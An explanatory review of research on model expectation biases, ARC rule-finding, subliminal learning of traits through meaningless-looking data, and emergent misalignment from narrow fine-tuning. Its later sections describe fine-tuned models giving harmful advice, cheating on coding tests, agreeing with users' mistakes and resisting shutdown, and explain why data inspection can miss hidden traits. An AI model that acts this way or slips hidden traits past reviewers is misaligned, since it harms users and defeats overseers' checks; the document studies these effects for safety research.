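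In one of two experiments that looked inside models for the missing information, Vo and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the output of image encoders, the parts of vision-language models that turn a picture into numbers. The classifier identified the number of legs with 95.26% accuracy, so the encoders had preserved that information. The experiment can't have tested the five commercial models directly, because their internal activity isn't public. It also doesn't show that the rest of the model could easily use the information.

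Alzahrani and colleagues measured attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next step of the computation. When Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly, it gave the relevant parts of the picture 35.2% more attention than when it was wrong. For Gemma-3-4B the difference was 19.6%. This is only a correlation, so the researchers also increased the attention artificially. Accuracy rose in all 14 open-weight models, even though the pictures contained no new information. But the average gain of 3.3 points is an upper estimate, because the researchers tried 12 settings and reported the best one for each model.

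Training without photographs can also change the models' answers. Alam trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL to count legs on simple computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals. Their accuracy on the altered animals in VLMBias rose from 0% to 34.6% for the smaller model and 21.8% for the larger one. Improvements on logos, flags and other objects were smaller and less consistent. The models could therefore extract at least some of the leg counts from photographs before this training, but hadn't used them in their answers.

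Poor vision explains some of the errors, particularly with small details and large numbers. But it doesn't explain why so many of the wrong answers are the usual count when the parts are few and large, or why a warning or an upside-down picture helps.

### The same board under reversed rules

Alam separated expectation from vision more completely by changing the rules of a game while keeping the picture the same. He used finished positions from four games: noughts and crosses, Connect Four, Reversi, and Dots and Boxes. Each question gave a rule and asked who had won or lost. In Reversi, for instance, the player with more pieces normally wins, but under the reversed rule the player with fewer does.

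| Version of the question | Usual rule | Reversed rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Winner" and "loser" | 67.1% | 52.5% |
| Made-up words for the two outcomes | 65.4% | 63.1% |
| Made-up words, defined as favourable and unfavourable | 66.2% | 53.5% |
| No winner, only a question about the board | 71.0% | 68.8% |

Guessing would give 50%. The boards were identical under both rules, so poor vision can explain why the scores are low but not why they are lower for the reversed rule. Models could identify the player with fewer pieces almost as well as the player with more (last row), but they had trouble naming the one with fewer as the winner.

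When the question called the outcomes by made-up words, "KAP" and "POM", models applied the reversed rule almost as accurately as the usual one. The gap returned when the question defined KAP as the favourable outcome. Models therefore seem to associate having more pieces with a good result, even when they have just read a rule that says otherwise.

With the ordinary wording, 13 of the 14 models did worse under the reversed rule. GPT-5.2, the most accurate, scored 88.0% under the usual rule and 76.4% under the reversed one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the exception, scoring 66.8% and 71.7%. When Alam told the models to reason step by step, average accuracy rose to 85.0% and 74.1%, but most of the gap remained. Reasoning combined with the made-up words almost closed it (84.8% and 84.1%).

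Expectations also affect how readily models learn new names. Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, showed five models a picture with an invented name, then asked them to name an altered version of it. The models used the new name least often for things they already knew, such as a chair called a "blomwich", and most often for objects unlike anything real. Once they accepted a name, they applied it too widely. In a separate rating task, people rejected the name for some altered objects where the models still accepted it.

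### Familiar problems in text

The same error can occur with text alone. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball, so the ball costs 5p. If the puzzle is changed so that the bat simply costs £1, the ball costs 10p. The two versions share nearly every word, and a system that repeated the answer to the familiar one would still give 5p.

Early evidence of such failures came from letter-string puzzles, such as "if *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *ijk* change to?" *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) summarises this work. A 2023 study found that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, solved the puzzles about as accurately as people. Later studies of GPT-3 and GPT-4 found that some variations of the puzzles lowered the models' accuracy but not people's.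 These models are now several generations old, so the results don't show how current ones would do.

In more recent work, Alam replaced the pictures of the game boards with boards drawn in text characters. The 14 models he tested averaged 69.2% under the usual rule and 58.6% under the reversed one. This gap of about 11 points is somewhat smaller than the 15 points with pictures, but it shows that much of the problem comes from how models handle the rule. Because the models answered directly, the test doesn't show whether step-by-step reasoning would close the gap in text.

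### Right answers from unintended rules

In all these tests, the expected answer was wrong, so the error was visible. A model can also reach the right answer by a rule that nobody intended. Researchers have looked for this in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids and what they turn into, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

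Scores on ARC have risen quickly. The best program in a 2024 competition solved about 54% of the hidden puzzles. A preview version of OpenAI's o3 then solved 76% of a different hidden set on its low-effort setting and 88% on its high-effort one. Beger and colleagues asked whether models reach such scores by finding the same rules as people.

ConceptARC is a collection of 480 relatively simple test grids built around 16 ideas, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) found GPT-4 far behind people on these puzzles. By 2025, o3 produced the right grid 75.6% of the time when it received the puzzles as text and could run Python programs, compared with 73% for people, who saw them as pictures.

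Beger and colleagues also had the models state their rules, which they then compared by hand with the intended ones. For the grids that each solver got right, the share of rules that were unintended or simply wrong was:

- about 27% for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro
- about 19% for Claude Sonnet 4
- about 7% for people

One puzzle shows three coloured squares in a row, and the rule is to keep the middle one. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the colours that appeared least often, sort them by number and return the second smallest. This fitted the examples and happened to give the right answer. In another puzzle, the rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the objects by size and then by colour number, and removed the first two. That also fitted the examples but gave the wrong grid.

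The colours have numbers only because the researchers wrote each grid as a table of digits from 0 to 9. The order of the digits means nothing in the puzzle, but the models could use it because they received the digits, while the people did not. Some people might also have used the order if they had been given the digits, but nobody has tested this. The models' rules also mentioned cells, rows and values more often than people's rules did, and objects and shapes less often.

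The comparison with people is also uncertain because, for about 19% of their correct grids, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those rules were unintended, the human share would rise from 7% to 26%, almost the same as o3's 27%. That is an extreme assumption, but the true difference could be smaller than the gap between 7% and 27%.

A model's stated rule is reasonable evidence of how it reached its answer, but not proof. In the cases that Beger and colleagues checked, the model's grid matched the stated rule more than 90% of the time.

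When the models received the puzzles as pictures, their accuracy instead understated their grasp of the rules. With Python, o3 produced the right grid only 29.2% of the time but stated the intended rule 40.0% of the time. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 5.8% and 23.5%. Poor vision was part of the problem here, as the models often misread the size of the grid.

The three models Beger and colleagues tested date from 2025, so these percentages can't be applied to the models of 2026. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested newer open-weight models. They wrote a program to generate 1,600 new puzzles, which no model could have seen in training. Each puzzle has three examples and ten test grids. A rule that fits the examples by coincidence might work on one test grid but is unlikely to work on all ten.

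Qwen3.5-27B, released in February 2026, scored highest, with 63.48% of the test grids correct. Gemma-4-31B came second with 58.00%. But even the best model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. That share would be about 63% if the model got either all or none of each puzzle's grids right, and about 1% if its errors fell at random. The actual share is between these, so the models often had a rule that worked on only some grids, or had the right rule and made mistakes in applying it. Mondorf and colleagues did not compare stated rules with the intended ones, so their scores can't distinguish between these two causes.

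The models' internal representations grouped the puzzles by what happens to the objects, such as whether they move, disappear or change colour. Ideas such as "inside and outside", which the designers had used to organise the collection, had less influence. The models had therefore learned general patterns that hold across many puzzles, but these weren't mainly the patterns the designers had in mind.

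## Traits passed on through data that looks meaningless

A language model can pick up a trait from training data even when people can't find the trait in that data. Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Their paper, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. In the basic experiment, the researchers tell one model to love owls and have it write lists of numbers. They then train a second model on the lists, and it names the owl as its favourite animal much more often than before. Like non-robust image features, the lists contain a pattern that a model can learn but people can't see.

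### The original experiment

The first model is the teacher and the second is the student. Both start as copies of the same language model. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. The researchers give the teacher a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, which tells it that it loves a certain animal and thinks about it all the time.
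2. The teacher continues short sequences of random numbers.
3. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. The student trains on the remaining replies without seeing the system prompt, then answers questions about its favourite animal.

Cloud and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models for much of this work. Students of the owl-loving teacher named owls over 60% of the time, according to the news summary *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits* (Particle.news, 2026). A model that had not trained on that teacher's numbers did so about 12% of the time. Traits also passed through code and worked solutions to simple maths problems. The effect was less reliable in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open-weight model, where it appeared for only four animals (cat, penguin, panda and phoenix).

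The trait can also be harmful. Nature Asia's press notice (2026) describes students trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher, one that tends to give harmful answers. The students also gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

Cloud and colleagues also tested whether the numbers carried a hidden message that a reader could decode. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that a separate language model could not identify the trait from the data. The student model could not identify it either when the researchers put hundreds or thousands of examples in its prompt instead of training it on them. Shuffling the numbers across replies sharply reduced the effect, which suggests that their arrangement mattered as well as their frequency. The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student started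 from the same model.

### Why a small step moves the student towards the teacher

The shared starting point helps explain the effect. Both models start with parameters $\theta_0$, and the teacher's parameters then become $\theta_0 + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is small. If $J$ is the matrix of how much each output on the training prompts changes when each parameter changes, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's initial outputs by about $J\Delta$.

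Suppose the student trains to reduce half the squared difference between its outputs, $f(\theta)$, and the teacher's:

$$L(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert f(\theta) - f(\theta_0 + \Delta)\rVert^2.$$

At the starting point, the gradient of this loss is about $-J^{T}J\Delta$. Training moves against the gradient, so a step of size $\eta$ changes the student's parameters by

$$u = \eta\, J^{T}J\Delta.$$

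The inner product of this movement with $\Delta$ shows whether the student is heading towards the teacher:

$$\Delta^{T}u = \eta\,\Delta^{T}J^{T}J\Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

A squared length can't be negative, so neither can the inner product, and a small step never takes the student away from the teacher. The inner product is zero only if, to this approximation, the teacher's change has no effect on these outputs. The argument doesn't depend on what the data are about.

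Training can move a student closer to its teacher without passing on the teacher's trait. Consider a model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, that both start at 0. Its output on number prompts is $a+b$, and its liking for cats is $2a-3b$. If the teacher's parameters are $(0.2, 0.1)$, its output on number prompts is 0.3 and its liking for cats is 0.1. One training step on the teacher's number output, with $\eta = 0.1$, takes the student to $(0.03, 0.03)$. The student's parameters are now closer to the teacher's, but its liking for cats has fallen from 0 to $-0.03$.

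The trait itself must increase in the student if the teacher acquired it through one small gradient step that made it like cats more. The teacher's change then points along $(2, -3)$, the direction in which the liking grows fastest. Any small enough step that has a positive inner product with this direction raises the liking. With the teacher at $(0.2, -0.3)$, the student's step is $(-0.01, -0.01)$, and its liking for cats rises by 0.01.

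### What the derivation leaves open

In the main experiments, the teacher has a system prompt but the same parameters as the student, so $\Delta$ is zero and the derivation doesn't apply directly. It fits better with the experiments in which Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned the teacher to have the trait.

The derivation also doesn't predict how large the effect will be. The guarantee holds even if the student's preference changes by a millionth of a percentage point, so it can't explain why preferences for some animals transfer well and others barely at all. In practice, students take many steps, learn from sampled numbers instead of the teacher's full output, and often use optimisers that rescale the gradient. The inequality isn't guaranteed to hold under these conditions.

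*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) addresses teachers whose trait comes from a system prompt. A steering vector is a fixed direction that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. Blank and colleagues argue that the system prompt acts much like a steering vector and that the student learns a similar one. Adding the student's vector to the original model produced the trait, and removing it eliminated nearly all the effect.

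Hadley and Gultepe's results conflict with this explanation. They could train a steering vector on numbers from a teacher that had been given one, but not on numbers from a prompted teacher. The experiments used different models, so the explanation may hold for some models and not others. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) supports it. Using prompted teachers and a third model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the paper found that a constant vector could reproduce much of what the students had learned.

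### Whether the effect depends on low-rank fine-tuning

Many researchers fine-tune open models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Instead of changing a whole matrix of parameters $W_0$, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

The rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the change can have, and $\alpha$ scales its size. A rank-8 update to a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix has 64,000 trainable numbers instead of 16 million.

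Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is an artefact of low-rank adaptation (LoRA). They trained Qwen2.5-7B at several ranks on 10,000 examples from a teacher model with a preference for cats. Before training, 9.5% of Qwen's answers named cats. After training, the share was 10.7% at rank 2, 39.0% at rank 8 and 1.4% at rank 128. Full fine-tuning, which changes every parameter, did not pass on the preference.

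In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) traced the rise and fall to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Nief and colleagues had used the same rate at every rank, but low ranks need a higher one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, the effect was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. With 25,800 examples, students named cats 87% of the time at rank 1 and 3% after full fine-tuning. With 500,000 examples, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly.

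These results refute the claim that the effect requires LoRA. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also produced it with full fine-tuning, in a much smaller model. But Nief and colleagues' observation that full fine-tuning fails on small datasets still holds. Feng and colleagues chose the learning rates that gave the strongest transfer while keeping the student's text coherent. Their figures therefore show how much of the trait can pass at each rank. A developer who chose a learning rate for other reasons might see less.

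Feng and colleagues think inductive bias explains the pattern. A student can fit a few thousand number lists by memorising them, but each new list makes memorising harder. A general change, such as a liking for cats, may be a simpler way to fit them all. If so, restricting the rank or penalising large changes should favour the general change, and both strengthened transfer. At higher ranks, training 40 times on the same 10,000 examples produced less transfer than training twice on 25,800 different ones. These results fit the explanation, but the researchers have not directly measured how simple a liking for cats is for a model.

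Nief and colleagues also found that students often showed the trait only when the system prompt was the same in testing as in training. In one case, the training prompt identified the student as ChatGPT. The student named wolves in 97.9% of its answers with that prompt, but in only 0.9% with Qwen's default prompt. Feng and colleagues tested their students with the prompt used in training, so their results don't contradict this finding.

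### Whether the numbers have any connection to the trait

Hadley and Gultepe argue that the links between a teacher model's traits and the numbers it writes are mostly accidents of the model's parameters, perhaps caused by random starting values or by interference between features in superposition. If a cat-loving teacher wrote more nines because people say that cats have nine lives, the link would instead have a meaning, and a careful reader might find it.

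The researchers tested this by adding random noise to a model's parameters and using the same noisy copy as teacher and student. Noise should weaken meaningful links but create new accidental ones. Subliminal learning became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times stronger in Llama 3.1 8B. This is good evidence that accidental links can carry a trait, but, as the researchers acknowledge, it doesn't show that they do so in a model without added noise.

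Their account also predicts that similar traits need not produce similar numbers, but Zhao and Zhong (2026) found in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* that they often do. They gave teachers 30 possible traits in each category, such as colours or animals, and measured how the student's probability of every answer changed. A teacher whose favourite colour was emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald". Related traits reinforced one another in all 30 experimental conditions, and teachers with similar effects on number choices tended to have similar effects on students.

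The teacher's own trait gained more than the 29 other traits in about 25% of the 900 cases, compared with about 3% expected if it had no advantage. In the remaining 678 cases, some other trait gained more.

These findings conflict with the idea that the numbers preserve no relation between traits, but they are compatible with a weaker version of it. The link between green and a particular number could be accidental, while emerald shares that link because the model represents the two colours similarly. The numbers would then reflect how the model organises colours, even though they would mean nothing to a reader.

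Researchers also disagree about Llama 3.1 8B. Nief and colleagues found almost no subliminal learning in it, whereas Hadley and Gultepe's student models named the target animal nearly 100% of the time after training on numbers generated by a prompted teacher. Hadley and Gultepe used three times as many examples (30,000) and different training settings. Feng and colleagues' results suggest this could matter, but they didn't test Llama.

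### Transfer between different models

Tang and colleagues tested whether teacher and student need to share a starting point for a trait to pass between them. They used Pythia, a family of small language models, and trained many students under different settings. Comparison students trained on numbers from a teacher with no preference for the target animal. The table shows how many of the other students gave that animal a higher probability than any comparison student did.

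| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

Even the result in the last row is far above chance. Preferences also passed between Pythia and OLMo, model families with different architectures. So the effect doesn't require a shared starting point, though it is much stronger with one. The original experiments suggested that a shared starting point was necessary, and Hadley and Gultepe assume it is. The derivation can't explain the weaker effect between models with different starting points, because it only applies when the difference between their parameters is small.

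Part of the signal may lie in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers, drawn at the frequencies the teacher had used for its first number. Between copies of the same model, these lists kept 40–92% of the effect in Pythia but only 5–36% in OLMo. The Pythia result differs from the original shuffling test, where keeping the same numbers in a different order was not enough. Both results can be right if models differ in how much of the signal lies in these frequencies.

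### From numbers to pictures

Amjith and colleagues tested whether a trait learned from numbers also affects how a model handles images. They trained 56 students of Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, on number sequences alone. In 53 of them, the internal representations of unrelated pictures moved towards pictures of the teacher's favourite thing. For animals and colours, the average shift was 5.44% of the distance from pictures of other things in the category to pictures of the favourite.

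The researchers then used the students to interpret prompts for an image generator. With a student that favoured cats, the prompt "My favorite cute creature" produced cats 8.9 percentage points more often. Students with a favourite colour or art style hardly changed the pictures.

Students often picked up the teacher's topic but not its attitude. When asked which animal they loved, students of a cat-loving teacher named cats in 42% of answers and students of a cat-hating teacher in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. A student that talks about cats more often may therefore have learned only that cats are important. The attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite 65% of the time if their teacher loved it and 3% of the time if their teacher hated it.

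### What reading the data can miss

A trait can pass through training data in which no single example is suspicious, so people who inspect the data by looking for suspicious examples can miss it. Suppose a teacher model with the trait writes a certain number 1.2% of the time instead of 1%. Nobody could notice this in a list of ten numbers. Among 100,000 numbers, it would appear about 1,200 times instead of 1,000, a difference of more than six standard deviations. An inspector could find the difference by counting, but only with a comparison set from the same model without the trait, and still couldn't tell from the count what the trait was.

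Reading the data is a better way to detect a hidden trait when the data are ordinary prose. In a related method called phantom transfer, a teacher model with a preference answers everyday questions, and a filter removes answers that seem to reveal the preference. Feng and colleagues report that later work found subtle traces of it in the remaining answers, which people and language models could often identify. But filtering text written by a biased model isn't enough in general, because another method, logit-linear selection, generates no text. It picks examples that a biased model would favour from an existing dataset, so an inspector could check the origin of every example and still miss the bias in the selection.

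Looking inside the model before training has had limited success. Hadley and Gultepe found no trace of the trait in the model's activity as it processed the numbers. They did find a trace in Gemma's gradients, but only when the teacher had a steering vector, and they were comparing the gradients with animal directions they already knew.

Inspectors also can't declare a dataset safe without knowing how a developer will use it, because the same numbers can have no visible effect in one training run and a strong effect in another. They need to know which model wrote or selected the data. They also need to train a student the way the developer plans to, then test it with the system prompt it will have in use. The trained parameters may provide another check. Amjith and colleagues translated the changes in each student's parameters into words and identified the trait of nearly every student, including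 traits that never appeared in its pictures. They tested this method on simple traits such as animals and colours, so it may not work as well for more complicated behaviour.

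## How narrow fine-tuning changes behaviour in general

A reader would notice nothing unusual in the number lists used in subliminal learning. But people can also misjudge what a model will learn when they understand every training example. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad answer makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

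### From insecure code to harmful advice

Betley and colleagues discovered by accident in 2025 that language models fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to give malicious answers to general questions. The training data consisted of 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

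The wider change in behaviour did not appear in two control conditions. In one, the models trained on secure code. In the other, they trained on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. Learning to write insecure code therefore can't explain the wider change by itself. The same flawed code that would harm someone expecting working software is helpful to someone who wants to learn about flaws.

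As with the cows and camels, more than one rule fits the examples. A model could learn to put flaws in code, or to harm the user whatever the topic.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and then replaced the code with bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They tested GPT-4o on 44 questions and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money.

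Fine-tuning on incorrect advice caused broad misalignment whichever subject the advice covered, while fine-tuning on correct advice did not. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, although part of this difference may come from the scoring, which excluded absurd answers. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so it isn't just a loss of that training.

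Wang and colleagues also produced misalignment with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. When they rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for incorrect answers, it became more misaligned on other subjects, even though it had no text by a misaligned author to copy.

Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, mainly in very large ones. It also found that stopping training early usually prevented the effect while keeping over 90% of the performance on the intended task. But in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues produced the effect in a Qwen model with only 14 billion parameters by training it on risky financial advice.

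Some of the disagreement comes from measurement. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the reported rate depends on the judge and the threshold for counting an answer as misaligned, as well as on the training data and model. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) applied two sets of grading instructions to the same 547,156 answers about medicine and home repairs. The share graded unsafe was 25.4% with their own instructions and 4.3% with those from the original study.

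### Old bird names and a nineteenth-century persona

Fine-tuning can change a model's general behaviour even when the training data contain nothing harmful. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported an effect they called weird generalization. After they fine-tuned a model on outdated names for birds, it began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century. Again, the data fit both a narrow rule, using old names for birds, and a broad one, answering everything as someone from that period would. Both rules produce the old names, but the broad one also changes the answer to "What year is it?"

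*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) counts six datasets in that study, including one of city names. The side effects of fine-tuning on them included personas from other eras and a pro-Israel slant.

To find many more examples, Ye and colleagues built a program that searches for ordinary-looking datasets with a chosen side effect. The program fine-tunes a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on a dataset of about 150 questions and answers, then checks whether the target behaviour has become more common. The researchers collected 6,575 datasets for eight target behaviours, including resisting shutdown, acting distressed and answering as if in the nineteenth century. One dataset contained everyday questions unrelated to distress, but the model trained on it responded to criticism with repeated apologies.

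The side effects often carried over to other models. Overall, 72% of the datasets produced the target behaviour in each of five other models, and the share was 85% for the nineteenth-century persona. This makes it unlikely that the bird names result was peculiar to one model. However, the side effects were often modest, and some did not reappear when the researchers trained on the same data again. The program was searching for surprising datasets, so the collection doesn't show how often ordinary training data have such effects.

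### Why a general change may be easier to learn

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning changes a persona, meaning a pattern of behaviour that is consistent across topics. During pretraining, a language model learns to continue text by many kinds of writer, including malicious and sarcastic ones. Wang and colleagues propose that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a persona that already makes such answers likely, because this reduces the loss. The persona also affects answers on other topics, so those change too.

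The effect of availability described earlier suggests why this could be easier than learning an exception for one topic. In the simple model with two weights, a feature ten times as large gained influence 100 times as fast at first. By the same calculation, if a general persona were three times as available as a rule for one topic, it would account for nine-tenths of the first change in the model's answers. Since only the persona applies to other topics, answers there would change nine-tenths as much as answers on the trained topic. The ratio of three is made up, and nobody has measured it in a real model.

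The training data doesn't correct the general change, because no example pairs an unrelated question with a good answer. The persona explanation also fits the educational control, since a helpful persona would write insecure code for a user who asked for it.

Wang and colleagues looked for personas inside GPT-4o by using a sparse autoencoder to separate the model's activity into 2.1 million features. They selected 1,000 features that had become more active after training on bad advice, then artificially increased or reduced each one. The feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it "toxic persona". Increasing it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and reducing it in the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. Several of the other features with strong effects were related to sarcasm.

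The written reasoning of the models trained by reinforcement learning supports the same conclusion. Models rewarded for bad advice mentioned personas other than ChatGPT more often, and one referred to a "bad boy persona".

These experiments are good evidence that the features influence misaligned behaviour, but weaker evidence for a single evil character. The researchers chose the features partly for their effect on misalignment, and "persona" is an interpretation of the texts that activate them. Models trained on different datasets also misbehaved in different ways, and no model's behaviour matched the effect of any single feature.

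Pretraining that makes a model better behaved does not seem to prevent narrow fine-tuning from making it misaligned. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models with different pretraining, some of which had much lower rates of misalignment before fine-tuning. All four became misaligned after training on each of three harmful datasets. If the persona explanation is right, better pretraining made harmful personas less active by default, but fine-tuning could still activate them.

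### When a learned behaviour stays in one context

Some behaviours remain tied to the context in which a model learned them. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on two kinds of persona. The default persona is the one a model has without special instructions, and it influences behaviour in every context. A local persona belongs to a particular system prompt. Zhao and colleagues predict that training will have broad effects if it changes the default persona and narrow ones if it changes only a local persona.

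They trained models to mention goblins, reason briefly, agree with users' mistakes, or cheat on coding tests. The goblins come from a real case at OpenAI, where a chatbot rewarded for creature metaphors under a "nerdy" persona also used them elsewhere. With two models, four behaviours and 15 system prompts, the researchers produced 120 fine-tuned models. They measured how narrowly each behaviour generalised:

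$$\text{narrowness} = \text{rate under the training prompt} - \text{average rate under other prompts}.$$

If a model mentions goblins in 90% of answers under its training prompt and 30% under the others, the narrowness is 60 percentage points.

The researchers estimated how far a system prompt's persona was from the default by comparing the model's average internal activity on 10,000 web texts with and without the prompt. Behaviours learned under prompts further from the default generalised more narrowly, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Developers can measure this distance before fine-tuning, so it could help them predict how far a behaviour will spread.

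To test whether the distance causes the difference or only correlates with it, Zhao and colleagues also changed the distance. Before teaching a behaviour under a "playful" prompt, they trained the model to respond to web text under that prompt as it would by default. For comparison, they trained it to match an "amnesiac" persona instead, or trained it under a different prompt.

| First stage of training | Distance from default | Narrowness, goblins | Narrowness, agreeing with mistakes | Narrowness, cheating on tests |
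|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Playful prompt matched to default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Playful prompt matched to amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| "Echo" prompt matched to amnesiac | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Moving the playful prompt close to the default made all three behaviours generalise more broadly, as the model predicts. But in the last row, agreement with mistakes became less narrow even though the distance hardly changed. Distance therefore isn't the only influence, and some of the broadening may come from the extra training itself.

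In another experiment, the researchers added a penalty for changing the model's responses under a reference persona. During reinforcement learning, the penalty reduced cheating on coding tests from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, and the model kept its gains in accuracy. This suggests that developers can protect general behaviour while a model learns a specific task.

The evidence for emergent misalignment is less direct. Zhao and colleagues varied the system prompt, whereas the insecure-code experiment is about transfer from one topic to another. Zhao and colleagues' distance measure might also reflect any similarity between prompts, such as wording or format, and not only persona.

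### Similarity to the training data

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that general similarity explains emergent misalignment better than a change of persona does. They took 822 questions that people had asked chatbots and that a model could plausibly answer harmfully. Before any harmful training, they measured how far each question was from the centre of the training data in the model's internal activity. They then fine-tuned the model and scored how harmful its answers were.

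The closer a question was to the training data, the more harmful the answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for models without the harmful training. The correlations are between averages for groups of up to 20 questions, using the layer that gave the best result, so distance would predict the harmfulness of a single answer less well.

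In three of the four datasets, questions near the training data were also more open-ended, which could partly explain the harmful answers. In the insecure-code dataset, distance from the training data was not strongly related to open-endedness, but it still predicted how harmful the answers were.

Li and colleagues also changed the format of the training data while keeping its meaning. In a dataset of unpopular tastes, for example, they turned a stated love of out-of-tune recorder solos into a Python function that returned the same statement. Across the datasets they tested, changing the format reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. A persona explanation based only on what the answers mean would not predict such a large drop.

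They also found no single direction in the model's activity that represented misalignment in general. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions for bad medical advice and bad financial advice were similar (a cosine similarity of 0.77), but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made the model more misaligned.

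Li and colleagues gave models an evil persona through a system prompt. Distance from the training data did not affect how harmful these models' answers were, although it did for fine-tuned models. This is good evidence that fine-tuning does not simply switch the whole model to another persona, but it doesn't rule out a persona that is strongest near the training data and weaker elsewhere.

Distance predicts which questions a harmful dataset will affect most, but it doesn't explain why, in the original experiment, the same insecure code had no such effect when the user asked for it in order to learn. The purpose of the request seems to matter as well as its similarity to other questions.

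Rao and colleagues found that answer length can affect the results of fine-tuning. They trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice. The model seemed to recover from misalignment after only 40 safe examples and to resist further harmful training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again.

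Wang and colleagues reduced GPT-4o's misalignment to 0.1% with 35 short training steps on secure code, and to 0.5% with the same number on correct health advice. Recovery after training on an unrelated subject fits the idea of a general persona, but Rao and colleagues' experiment shows that researchers need to match the surface features of the good and bad data before drawing that conclusion.

### What researchers expected

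Ye and colleagues tested whether people could predict the side effects of 64 of their datasets. They recruited 25 machine learning researchers and excluded four who failed an attention check. The remaining 21 each read eight datasets and chose which of eight behaviours each dataset would produce. They could see all 150 examples in a dataset, and typically spent 2.6 minutes on it.

Many datasets produced several of the behaviours, so Ye and colleagues counted any behaviour a dataset produced as a correct answer. On this measure, the researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. When only the intended behaviour counted, they were right 21% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

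GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86% and 57% on the two measures. Part of its advantage on the first came from often choosing "resisting shutdown", a behaviour that 67% of the datasets produced. Always giving that answer would have scored about 67%, slightly more than the human researchers scored. The model also had a large advantage on the second measure, which avoids this problem.

The researchers did worse on datasets whose effects AI models had also predicted poorly. Their confidence was a reasonable guide to their accuracy, but they described most of their answers as educated guesses. The datasets came from a search for surprising effects, so people might do better with ordinary ones.

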